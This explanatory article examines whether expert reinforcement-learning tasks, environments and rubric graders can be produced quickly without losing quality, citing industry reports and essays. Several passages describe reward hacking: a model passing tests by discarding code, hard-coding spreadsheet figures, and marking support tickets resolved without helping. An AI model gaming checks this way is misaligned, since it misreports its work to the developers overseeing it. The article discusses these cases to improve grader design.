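# Can expert training data for reinforcement learning be collected quickly without losing quality?

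## What expert data is and how reinforcement learning uses it

Expert data consists of tasks, answers, grading criteria and worked solutions that people skilled in a field write or check so that AI developers can train models on them. For example, a lawyer might write a question about a shipping company's liability and list the points a correct answer must contain, or a programmer might turn an old software bug into an exercise with automatic tests. Developers want much of this material for reinforcement learning, in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants) attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model to behave more as it did in the attempts that scored well.

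Demand for such tasks has risen quickly. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, says reinforcement learning makes up nearly half of its new data-training projects. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at startups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, and heard that the hard part is keeping quality up as the number of tasks grows.

### Tasks, environments and graders

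A task consists of an instruction to the model and a grader, which scores each attempt. An attempt, or rollout, is one complete try at the task. The model works inside an environment, such as a code repository or a simulated spreadsheet program, which determines what actions it can take and what they do. Some people in the industry use "environment" to mean a single task together with its setting, but these definitions follow Barber and Denain's.

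The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the AI developer Reflection trained its Beam model, gives a coding example. The instruction is to merge two branches of a program, one with a new login feature and one with new logging, so that the merged program keeps both features and still passes its tests. The environment is a sealed-off computer that holds the code and accepts typed commands. For tasks like this, the grader is usually a short script that inspects the resulting files and runs tests.

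If a careless grader only checked whether the tests passed, the model could discard one branch along with its tests, and the remaining tests would still pass. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A longer version of the same instruction requires the tests to exercise both features, which gives the grader something more definite to check. Graders can produce false positives, which reward bad attempts, and false negatives, which punish good ones. Reflection's team found that when the answer key to a physics question said 3.5 m/s, model graders were inconsistent about accepting 351 cm/s.

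The usual way to check a grader is to run it on a reference solution, which is a solution known to be correct. For tasks that start from a real change to a program, Reflection required the grader to fail the code from before the change and pass the code from after it. For command-line tasks, the reference solution had to earn full marks in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five.

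Office work is harder to grade, because a finished spreadsheet or slide deck has no test suite. *BankerToolBench* (2026) contains 100 investment-banking tasks that Lau, Dücker and colleagues built for the data vendor Handshake AI. One task is to build a financial model of a takeover of the software company PagerDuty by its larger peer Datadog, and to work out whether the deal would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share if Datadog paid in cash, in stock or half and half. The environment supplies files, market data and company filings. Another AI model opens the finished files and grades them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubrics average 150 criteria, each marked pass or fail and weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). The score is the weighted share of criteria that pass.

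OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the arithmetic for the merger model in its own script and pasted fixed numbers into the spreadsheet, so nothing would have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price. The attempt scored 22 out of 100, though a grader that checked only the final earnings figure might have passed it.

Some office tasks need a much simpler setup. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a task collection from the data vendor Mercor, includes a request for one company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. Its rubrics have one to ten criteria.

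### From chatbot ratings to rubrics

Before developers used such tasks, they took a much simpler approach. They paid crowds of workers to write example answers or to pick the reply they preferred from a few by a chatbot. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, dates this approach to about 2020 in Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the statistics behind those choices. A separate reward model learns to give each reply a number *r*, under the assumption that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

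$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. These scores are only estimates of people's taste, so with enough training the chatbot drifts towards replies that the reward model overrates, such as long-winded ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the estimated reward with a check. In a mathematics task, a program compares the model's final answer with a key and returns 1 or 0. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) credits the Tülu 3 project with introducing the method and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making it popular. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. Liu and colleagues point out that RLVR works only where a checker exists, and that the checker usually captures a narrow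 part of what makes an answer good. Mehta and colleagues give the example of IFEval, a widely cited test of whether models follow instructions. It relies on rules that a program can verify, and a model can write nonsense and still pass as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

Rubrics are an attempt to extend RLVR to professional work. They break a judgement, such as whether a memo is good, into many small yes-or-no questions that a model can check automatically. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert-written rubrics, and the average share of criteria it met on similar, unseen prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert data, so they have a stake in the result. But the model's scores also rose by 8 to 10 points on two tests from other groups.

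The change in grading also changed who does the work. Foody describes a move, heading into 2024, from low-skilled crowds to teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Experts are needed because someone writing a rubric to catch a junior banker's mistakes has to know what those mistakes would be.

### What a model learns from a group of attempts

A score by itself does not tell the training program what to change. The common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Reflection trained Beam with a variant of it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the central quantity, the advantage *A* of attempt *i*. If the attempt earns a reward *R*, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

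$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In words, it is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every step of the two successful attempts more likely and every step of the six failures less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. Because every step gets the score of the whole attempt, training reinforces a bad step in a successful attempt as much as a good one.

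If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the task, and the computing time is wasted.

The formula also gives rare successes a lot of weight. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +7.9, while each failure gets −0.13. This is useful when the success is real, but a false positive reinforces a mistake just as strongly, so a hard task needs a more trustworthy grader than an easy one. An incorrect answer key corrupts the advantage in the same way.

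### Why difficulty needs tuning

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. It determines how often a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. If attempts are independent and the pass rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
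| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a developer who pays for 64 attempts will get at least one success to learn from about three times in four. At a pass rate of 0.1%, all 64 attempts fail 94% of the time, and the money is wasted. A task that the model passes 98% of the time produces a useful failure as rarely as a 2% task produces a useful success.

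Developers' requests fit these numbers. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, since training on the easier ones can make the 0% tasks solvable. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches around 70% and move on to harder ones. The model could still learn from such a task with GRPO, because nearly every large group of attempts would contain some failures, so developers presumably drop it because the computing time is better spent on harder tasks. Foody's ideal is a task that the model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16.

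A pass rate depends on both the task and the model, so it changes as the model improves. When Reflection began training Beam, the model could reliably solve roughly 10% of the competitive-programming problems in its pool. By the end, it could solve roughly 70%. Expert tasks become less useful for training as models learn to solve them, so a supplier who wants to keep selling has to keep making harder ones.

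A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be either hard or impossible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists problems that can make a task look harder than it is, including a website the model can't reach, an overly strict memory limit and missing context. A leaked answer makes a task look easier than it is. Nobody can tell these cases from real difficulty by the pass rate alone, which is one reason a person still has to try the task.

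With partial credit, a model can learn from a group of responses even when none of them fully succeeds. Mehta and colleagues reward a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria more than one that meets 15, though they concede that this can also reward answers that are confidently wrong. Reflection instead used all-or-nothing rewards for its office tasks. It added up the criterion scores and gave 1 for totals above a threshold and 0 for totals below it.

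### From recruiting an expert to delivering a task

The market for training tasks is mostly closed to outsiders, and the fullest accounts of how tasks are made come from test collections that data vendors have published. We can use the Datadog merger model as the main example and draw on other producers' practices for the steps that Lau and colleagues did not take.

Handshake first recruited 172 bankers with at least two years of banking experience from its own network to make the tasks. They had to pass an assessment of their knowledge and accuracy, and then spent a day learning to write rubrics.

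The author picks a job they once did at a bank and phrases the instruction roughly as a senior colleague would have. Then the author does the work, which took bankers five hours per task on average and up to 21. The result becomes the reference solution. An AI model attempts the same task, and the author compares the two results and uses the differences to write the rubric. Handshake's bankers found the rubrics difficult to write. Committees were slow to agree, and rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly until the company supplied templates, target weights and criteria drafted by a model.

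Each criterion also has to mean the same thing to the grader as to its writer. Mehta and colleagues had the writers grade a reference response by hand and check that the model grader agreed. The writers then changed the response so that the correct verdict was reversed, and checked that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation. The writer had to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

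The next step is a blind solve, in which a second expert gets the instruction and the environment, but not the answer, and does the task from scratch. This is the most direct way to learn whether the task is possible and whether the rubric is fair to someone who did not write it. It takes about as much expert time as doing the task the first time, which may be why producers limit its use. Vidgen and colleagues had outside experts solve 96 of their 480 tasks and found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or background data in 10% of those 96. Handshake's reviewers also judged whether each task was feasible, but they could see the author's solution.

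The task then has to be hard to cheat on. Reflection tested its office tasks with AI attackers. Some could read the rubric and looked for ways to score points without doing the job, while others saw only what an honest solver would see and looked for ambiguities and shortcuts. One model then graded the results against the rubric, and another judged whether the work met its real purpose. Where the two disagreed, the rubric probably had a flaw. Mercor's staff and models also check the scores on ten ordinary attempts by the model that the customer wants to improve.

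People also review the tasks throughout this process. At Handshake, a second banker comments on everything, and the author revises until both are satisfied. Two final reviewers then accept or reject the task, and a rejection from either sends it back. At least four bankers work on each task before it is finished. *LifeVal* (2026), a collection of personal errands for AI assistants, used three rounds of human review. It also used one model to attempt each task and another to classify the failures as faults of the rubric, the prompt, the environment or the solver. People decided which of the proposed repairs to make.

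The delivered package contains the instruction, files, software and grader, and runs the same way on the buyer's machines. The buyer then checks the tasks again. For example, Reflection started with several million tasks from all its sources, kept nearly one million, and continued to remove tasks whenever a training run exposed a new way to cheat.

### Who supplies the tasks

A data vendor recruits experts or builds environments and sells the results to AI developers. Established vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing began by selling human-labelled data. Their main asset is people. As one founder told Barber and Denain, "they have the guys", and can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. A growing number of startups specialise in environments for programming, finance or using ordinary software.

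AI developers also have in-house teams, and one founder has recently seen "substantially more in-housing". An in-house team lets a developer avoid paying a vendor's margin and keep its training priorities secret. For some subjects, especially AI research, the best experts already work for the developer.

Software companies are the last kind of supplier. A company that makes an office application knows its quirks better than anyone who copies it. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many copies are buggy and useless for training. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe have partnerships with OpenAI. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help build environments or tasks, though the details are not public.

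Buyers mix these sources. Reflection used free public collections, vendors' tasks and machine-made tasks, which a program or a model generates with little or no human writing for each one. It judged the vendors' tasks good and difficult, but expensive.

### Three things that "scaling" can mean

People in the industry don't always say what they mean by scaling expert data, but it can mean increasing the number of tasks. More tasks of a familiar kind can often share an environment. Vidgen and colleagues got an average of 14.5 tasks from each simulated project, and a good copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds. The harder part is review, because the hundredth task author has to meet the same standard as the first.

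Growth can also mean harder tasks. Foody expects a shift from work that takes an AI model up to ten hours towards tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. An expert would need about half a year to solve a 1,000-hour task blind, so the checks that suit a five-hour banking job cannot simply be scaled up.

It can also mean covering more fields of work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a survey of methods for generating environments, treats this as a separate design choice from making each task more complex. A new field needs new experts and often new software to imitate, and its rubrics have to capture conventions that nobody on the project may have written down.

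Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. Reflection used an automated pipeline to turn Wikipedia articles into web-search questions. The questions were useful early in Beam's development, but most were too easy by the end of training.

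## The view that hurried collection produces bad data

People who make training tasks often say they could sell more of them if they could keep the quality up. Barber and Denain heard this from founders and researchers in early 2026. One founder of an environment startup called keeping quality up "the number one bottleneck that people see", and said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Another founder said it was the only limit on the company's revenue. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers struggled to find people who could oversee the contractors, and wondered how a manager could be sure the contractors were "not just using LLMs" (large language models).

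On this view, a vendor in a hurry will deliver worse tasks because it can add writers faster than it can add qualified reviewers. Some observers also blame vendors' habits. In the early 2026 essay *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai describes large data companies with "entrenched cultures that prioritize volume over quality". Engineers build environments for the next sale when they should be automating quality checks, and vendors can pass off poor data as good because few outsiders audit it.

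All of these sources except the researcher have a commercial interest in making these complaints. Founders benefit if customers believe that good tasks are scarce, and seanzcai offers to appraise and improve vendors' data. None of them gives a fault rate. Their complaints are better evidence of where bottlenecks occur than of how bad the delivered tasks are.

### What a broken environment does to training

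Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, wrote in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (June 2026) that vendors often sell buyers what amounts to broken software. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by acting in the environment, so a bug can distort every attempt that runs into it.

One of her examples is a practice copy of the program a sales team uses to track its customers. When many attempts run at once, the copy returns records that are several minutes old. The model loses points for acting sensibly on the old records, so it learns to send routine emails and leave the sales records alone.

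The GRPO formula shows why this can be worse than random error. Suppose four of eight attempts use the sales records properly, run into old data and fail, while the other four only send emails and pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every proper attempt gets an advantage of −1 and every evasive one gets +1. The old data pushes the model toward evasion every time, whereas crashes that struck attempts at random would penalize both approaches equally often, and most of the damage would cancel out over many groups.

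Other bugs have similar effects. If a customer-support environment rewards the model whenever a ticket's status changes to "resolved", the model learns to mark tickets resolved whether or not it has helped the customer. If the environment doesn't fully reset, an attempt can earn or lose points for what happened in the previous one. If a slow request silently returns a default value, the model never learns to retry.

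Auriel W wants environments to stop with an error when something breaks, so the developer can discard the attempt before the model learns from it. Her rule of thumb is that if the environment fails more than 5% of the time, the developer should fix it before blaming the model.

She doesn't single out speed as the cause, since a patient team can also write a caching bug. But some of these bugs only appear under load, and a vendor that tests an environment with a few manual attempts and ships it the same week will probably miss them. She also doesn't measure the harm in her examples, and training experiments with deliberately wrong answers are better evidence of it.

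A faulty task can waste more money than it cost to buy. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and the startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training.

### Why review falls behind writing

New writers can start quickly, as Handshake's bankers did after a day's training, but reviewers also have to know how models cheat and where graders go wrong, which they learn mostly by reading attempts.

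Reading ten of a model's attempts takes about 90 minutes, according to Auriel in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*. In one of her examples, which runs to 185 messages, the model was fixing a bug in a program. Its fix passed all the tests it had written for itself but failed the reference tests. Her checklist covers whether the model earned its score, whether it got stuck at the same point in several attempts, and whether a person could have solved the task with the same information. She thinks people can develop this judgement only by spending hours reading attempts.

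At her pace, reading ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. If the vendor wanted 5,000 tasks in the same period, it would need five people. Vendors can read fewer attempts per task, but then they will find fewer faults.

The most detailed timetable comes from Meta, where researchers train models to decide whether posts break the company's rules. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how the company gets expert verdicts, or labels, on individual posts. The staff who write the rules first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then train expert reviewers, which takes a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, but these often need several rounds of correction, and each round adds several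 weeks. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

The researchers based these figures on their knowledge of normal practice and did not measure the delays in an experiment. A label is much simpler than a task with its own environment and rubric, so vendors of expert tasks may well wait longer.

A tenfold rise in cost would leave the cost per label unchanged, because the number of labels also rises tenfold, from 300 to 3,000. The bigger problem is the wait. At 300 labels a week, 3,000 labels take ten weeks, and training and correction add months.

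The same researchers also found that they needed surprisingly few labels. Models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched models that had learned to imitate tens of thousands. In one test, a model answered each of 677 examples six times, and the researchers picked out the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.88, against 0.87 for all 677. A developer who can choose examples this well has less reason to hurry. But moderation of this kind is a single yes-or-no decision, and a general-purpose model needs far more variety, as with Beam, for which Reflection kept nearly a million tasks.

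### Paying by the piece

Contributors paid a fixed amount per task, or piece rate, earn more per hour by working faster, so they may work less carefully. Experiments have had mixed results. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, which compared paid and unpaid crowd workers on a difficult task, found that employers can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. But in a field experiment by Fest, of the University of Stavanger, performance pay greatly increased output and piece rates did not reduce quality, even though workers could easily have been less accurate. Piece rates probably put quality most at risk when the employer can't easily judge the work.

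Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (roughly "The hidden world of large-model data", 2026), a report on the Chinese data trade, describes how an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers went wrong. A leading AI developer in Beijing budgeted 50 yuan per question. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, and a second contractor passed it on at 12 to 15. The students who did the work got between 1.5 and 3 yuan, or 3–6% of the original price. Buyers can usually check only 3–5% of a delivery, so the outsourcing firms polished the first 5% and used scripts to fill in the rest. Huxiu took the story from another Chinese outlet and does not name the companies.

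Contributors can also get a chatbot to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Earlier studies it cites estimated that roughly a third of crowd workers use models for writing. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet detect model-written answers reliably.

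Vetted lawyers and bankers may have more to lose than crowd workers if a vendor catches them. But some vendors don't use experts at all. Jinyan Su, a researcher quoted by Huxiu, says that apart from a few leading companies, small data startups sell almost only model-generated data, and at most have someone glance over it.

Handshake's model-drafted rubric criteria showed that a model's help isn't always harmful. The danger is that a contributor will secretly submit a model's answer as the reference solution. If that answer is wrong, the grader may reward the same mistake the developer was paying an expert to correct.

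### How many faults reach the buyer

A little algebra shows what happens when review falls behind. Let *d* be the share of tasks that are faulty before review, *c* the share that reviewers check, and *k* the share of faults that they catch in the tasks they check. Suppose that they throw out every faulty task they catch and never throw out a good one. They then remove a share *dck* of all the tasks. The faulty tasks that remain are *d* − *dck* of the original number, so the share of delivered tasks that are faulty is:

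$$f = \frac{d(1 - ck)}{1 - dck}$$

Suppose that 30% of tasks are faulty before review and that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty tasks they check. If they check every task, *f* = (0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.24), or about 8%. If output grows fivefold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they can check only a fifth of the tasks, and *f* rises to about 26%. The table gives other cases, all with 30% of tasks faulty before review.

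| Share of tasks checked | Share of faults caught in them | Share faulty on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 5% | 80% | 29% |

The second and third rows match because *c* and *k* only appear multiplied together. A vendor that checks every task with beginners who catch half as many faults does no better than one that leaves half its tasks unchecked. Promoting writers to reviewers after a week may therefore achieve very little.

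A vendor can also refuse to deliver unchecked tasks. The share of faulty tasks then stays at 8%, but the vendor can't sell more than its reviewers can check. The founder who said that quality limited the company's revenue seems to have made this choice. So a shortage of reviewers can lead to either bad data or slow growth, depending on whether the vendor delivers unchecked tasks.

Real values of *d* and *k* are hard to find, but we can estimate them for SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks drawn from the records of 12 open-source Python projects. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) describes how OpenAI hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of these tasks. The developers flagged more than two thirds for removal, and OpenAI's final set had 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of those 500 were broken. If every flagged task was faulty, then roughly 72%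 of the tasks had faults before the review, and the developers caught about 92% of the faulty ones.

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about the rise of AI data companies, reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had substantial problems. The rate across all tasks may be lower, because the auditors only looked at tasks that already seemed suspicious.

Even so, starting with poor material can do as much damage as skipping review. In one collection, reviewers caught about nine faulty tasks in ten, but one in six of the tasks they approved was broken because so much of the raw material was bad. The tasks came from existing bug reports and code changes, so haste by paid writers can't explain this.

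The formula also requires the checked tasks to be typical of the whole batch, which was not true of the Chinese order. If the buyer had picked 5,000 of the 100,000 items at random, it could have estimated the share of faulty ones to within about 1.3 percentage points. But removing the faulty items in a 5% sample barely improves the batch, as the last row of the table shows, so a small sample is only useful if the buyer is prepared to send back the whole batch.

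### A ceiling or a delay?

If reviewers take two months to train, as at Meta, then a vendor whose output suddenly grows fivefold will produce a higher share of faulty tasks for two months. Once the new reviewers start work, that share falls back towards 8%. A vendor that expects the order can train reviewers early and avoid most of the increase.

Continuous growth is harder to deal with. Suppose output grows by 20% a month and the vendor always starts training enough reviewers for its current output. When they are ready two months later, output is 1.44 times as large, and they can check only 69% of it. With the other numbers as before, 16% of delivered tasks are faulty for as long as the growth continues. At 10% growth a month, 13% are faulty. The vendor can close the gap by hiring for the output it expects in two months, but it then has to pay reviewers for orders that may never come.

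There is some evidence that the industry is improving. In 2025, according to Huxiu, models often failed test tasks because the underlying system broke down, and running many attempts at once could crash an environment. Such failures were much less common in 2026. Buyers have also become stricter. Some now train a model with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist the supplier if the data doesn't help. Barber and Denain themselves expected the industry to look quite different within a year. However, fixing crashes is ordinary software engineering, and progress there is weak evidence that suppliers are getting better at judging a legal memo.

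The limit would be permanent only if the number of people able to review were fixed, or if the work changed faster than people could learn it. The second is more plausible. A supply-chain insider told Huxiu that what Chinese buyers want sometimes changes from month to month. A reviewer who needs two months of training may therefore be ready only after the customer wants something else. As models improve, reviewers also have to judge harder tasks and spot new ways of cheating.

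Experts may also be getting scarcer, despite what the founder cited by Barber and Denain said. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told Huxiu that building a network of experts has become difficult. Being a good Python programmer is no longer enough, and Mercor now looks for people with experience such as connecting a customer-management system to other software.

For familiar work, though, the argument only supports a delay while reviewers learn the job. At Meta that takes a couple of months, and Auriel's advice to put in the hours makes sense only if people can learn to read attempts well. The case for a lasting limit on speed is stronger for new fields and very long tasks, where few people have the experience to review and every check takes longer.

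Vendors can also help writers make fewer mistakes. In the fivefold example, if only 10% of tasks were faulty before review instead of 30%, the same overstretched reviewers would let through about 8.5%, which is almost as good as when they checked every task. Better instructions, templates and pay might achieve that without extra reviewers.

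## The view that money and organisation raise quality at a steady pace

Clearer instructions, blind solves and trained reviewers all cost money, and the large AI developers have plenty of it. Some people therefore expect tasks to improve steadily as developers spend more and suppliers get better at the work. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that developers would soon buy fewer tasks and pay far more for each. They were writing for Mechanize, which builds and sells environments. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, also expected better tasks, but he argued that such improvements were already part of the trend in AI progress and would keep it going but probably not speed it up.

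### Why Mechanize expected tasks to become expensive

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few tasks that engineers built by hand or many machine-made ones, which vary less and give a weaker training signal. Erdil and colleagues argued that the cost of computing should lead developers to favour the hand-built tasks.

They priced the computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The developer xAI was charging customers $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model, and a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell the same capacity at that price. An attempt at a SWE-bench task took about 20,000 tokens on average, but in Mechanize's experience attempts at the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting about five times longer each year, which pointed to 500,000 tokens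 by the summer of 2026. With 64 attempts at each task, the number that DeepSeek used to train R1, one training run costs:

$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \times 64 = \$480 \text{ per task}$$

Developers also reuse tasks in later experiments and training runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. The same calculation with August 2025's figure of 100,000 tokens gives $96 per run, or $480 over five uses. This fits the essay's claim that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

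Erdil and colleagues estimate task prices from computing costs by treating data and computing as complements, meaning that each is worth more when a developer has more of the other. They compare spending $100 on a task that uses $2,400 of computing to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They forecast that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, and that spending per task on data and on computing would rise in proportion.

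In *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay from the month before, Mechanize also called for full-time specialists to write the tasks instead of contractors (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025). The essay's example is an infrastructure engineer, whose systems have to stay secure and keep running when parts fail. Developers have rewarded coding assistants mainly for passing simple tests, and the assistants' code often falls short of these standards. A task that tests whether code meets them may take months of continuous attention to build, which a contractor working now and then can't give.

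### How much is worth spending on a task

Data and computing are complements, so a developer shouldn't neglect either, but that doesn't mean it should spend about the same on both. A sports car needs good tyres, for example, but they cost far less than the car.

A simple model shows what else the argument needs. Suppose that the computing for one task costs *c* and the developer pays *q* for the task. Suppose also that the task's training value grows as *q* to the power α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly quality responds to money. A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*q* + *c*) tasks, and their total value is:

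$$V = \frac{B\,q^{\alpha}}{q + c}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the best price:

$$q = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\,c$$

The table applies this to Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for computing.

| α | Gain in a task's value when its price doubles | Best price per task | Value lost by paying only $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | $2,400 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 15% | $600 | 16% |
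| 0.1 | 7% | $267 | 3% |

In every row the best price is a fixed multiple of the computing cost, so the model supports Mechanize's prediction that tasks will get more expensive as computing per task grows. But spending equally on tasks and computing is best only if α is 0.5, and Mechanize offers no measurement of how quality responds to price. The model also assumes that every additional task is worth as much as the last. If similar tasks become redundant, a developer should buy fewer and pay more for each, which would strengthen Mechanize's case.

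α probably isn't the same at every price. Greenblatt reckons that $100 buys about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate $200 buys two hours, which is less than half of what Handshake's bankers needed on average to do one of their own tasks. For $2,000 a vendor gets 20 hours, enough for the author to do a five-hour job, for a second expert to solve it blind, and for another ten hours of rubric writing and review. Going from $200 to $2,000 may therefore improve a task a great deal, while the next $2,000 has to go on refinements.

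The $2,400 figure may also be too high. Developers charge customers more than the computing costs them, and Greenblatt thinks the markup could easily be a factor of three. That would cut the computing cost to $800 and every best price in the table by two thirds. Mechanize would answer that the sale price is the true cost, because the developer could have sold the capacity. This is right if customers are waiting to buy it, but the true cost is lower if the chips would otherwise have sat idle or the developer would have had to cut its prices to sell more.

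Mechanize has a financial interest in this conclusion, since developers would pay more for its product if they agreed. Both essays end by advertising jobs for software engineers.

### Why Greenblatt expected no jump

Greenblatt was responding to people who told him that developers had so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that progress would leap ahead once they got good ones. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Keeping progress on trend has always required a supply of such advances, many of which look like breakthroughs to the people working on them. He would expect the trend to slow if developers had no promising improvements ahead.

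One objection is that developers had only just started to take environments seriously, so most of the gains were still to come. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be taken from other work that was nearly as useful. He argued that progress would speed up only if environments were a much better use of the same people and money, and he saw little public evidence of that. In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov suggested that developers might need until 2026 or 2027 to do RLVR well, just as Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots.

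Greenblatt doesn't rule out a break in the trend. He counts perhaps two very large breaks in about 20 years: deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, the scaling up of generative pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text. He also considered whether models would soon build good environments for themselves, but expected their help to grow gradually.

He did expect developers to spend heavily. He put OpenAI's total spending in 2025 at about $30 billion and Anthropic's at perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of that would be $1.5 billion and $300 million, so he took $1 billion as a plausible budget for environments and worked out what it would buy:

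| Price per environment | Number that $1 billion buys |
|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 |

An environment here means roughly one task. At $1,000 each, Beam's nearly one million tasks would have cost almost the whole $1 billion, which helps explain why Reflection didn't buy them all from vendors.

Greenblatt still thought Mechanize had overstated the likely spending on an average environment by a factor of ten or more. Companies already have an industrial process for buying more computing, but they would find it hard to increase spending on environments quickly and still use the money well. He therefore expected them to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning. He found Mechanize's figure more plausible for a few excellent environments.

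He also thought that know-how might account for more of the improvement than money. As people learn what makes an environment good, the same budget buys better ones. This is the most plausible form of the steady-progress view, because it explains how quality could rise even when prices don't. The drop in environment crashes that Huxiu reported between 2025 and 2026 is a small example. However, Greenblatt expects this know-how to transfer less well than other technical advances to models built several years later.

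### The dispute over computing costs

In the essay, Greenblatt guessed that a long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1 and that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, which puts the computing cost of a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000. He and Mechanize agree that spending on the task itself could reasonably be of the same order as the computing cost, so much of their disagreement is about how much the computing costs.

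A commenter called jsd attributed the gap to the cost of each attempt. Mechanize assumed 64 attempts per use and five uses, for a total of 320 attempts. That is well within Greenblatt's range, but Mechanize's calculation implies a cost of $7.50 per attempt. jsd added that 500,000 tokens per attempt isn't especially high, since hard programming tasks often use millions. Greenblatt replied that developers also train on many smaller tasks, which lowers the average, and that the gap was much narrower for the hardest programming tasks.

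Another reader, commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, thought his total was 10 or 100 times too low. This reader imagined about 100 rounds of training with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. But a developer would spend that much on one task only if it used the same task in every round, and a round normally mixes attempts at many tasks.

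### What developers have paid

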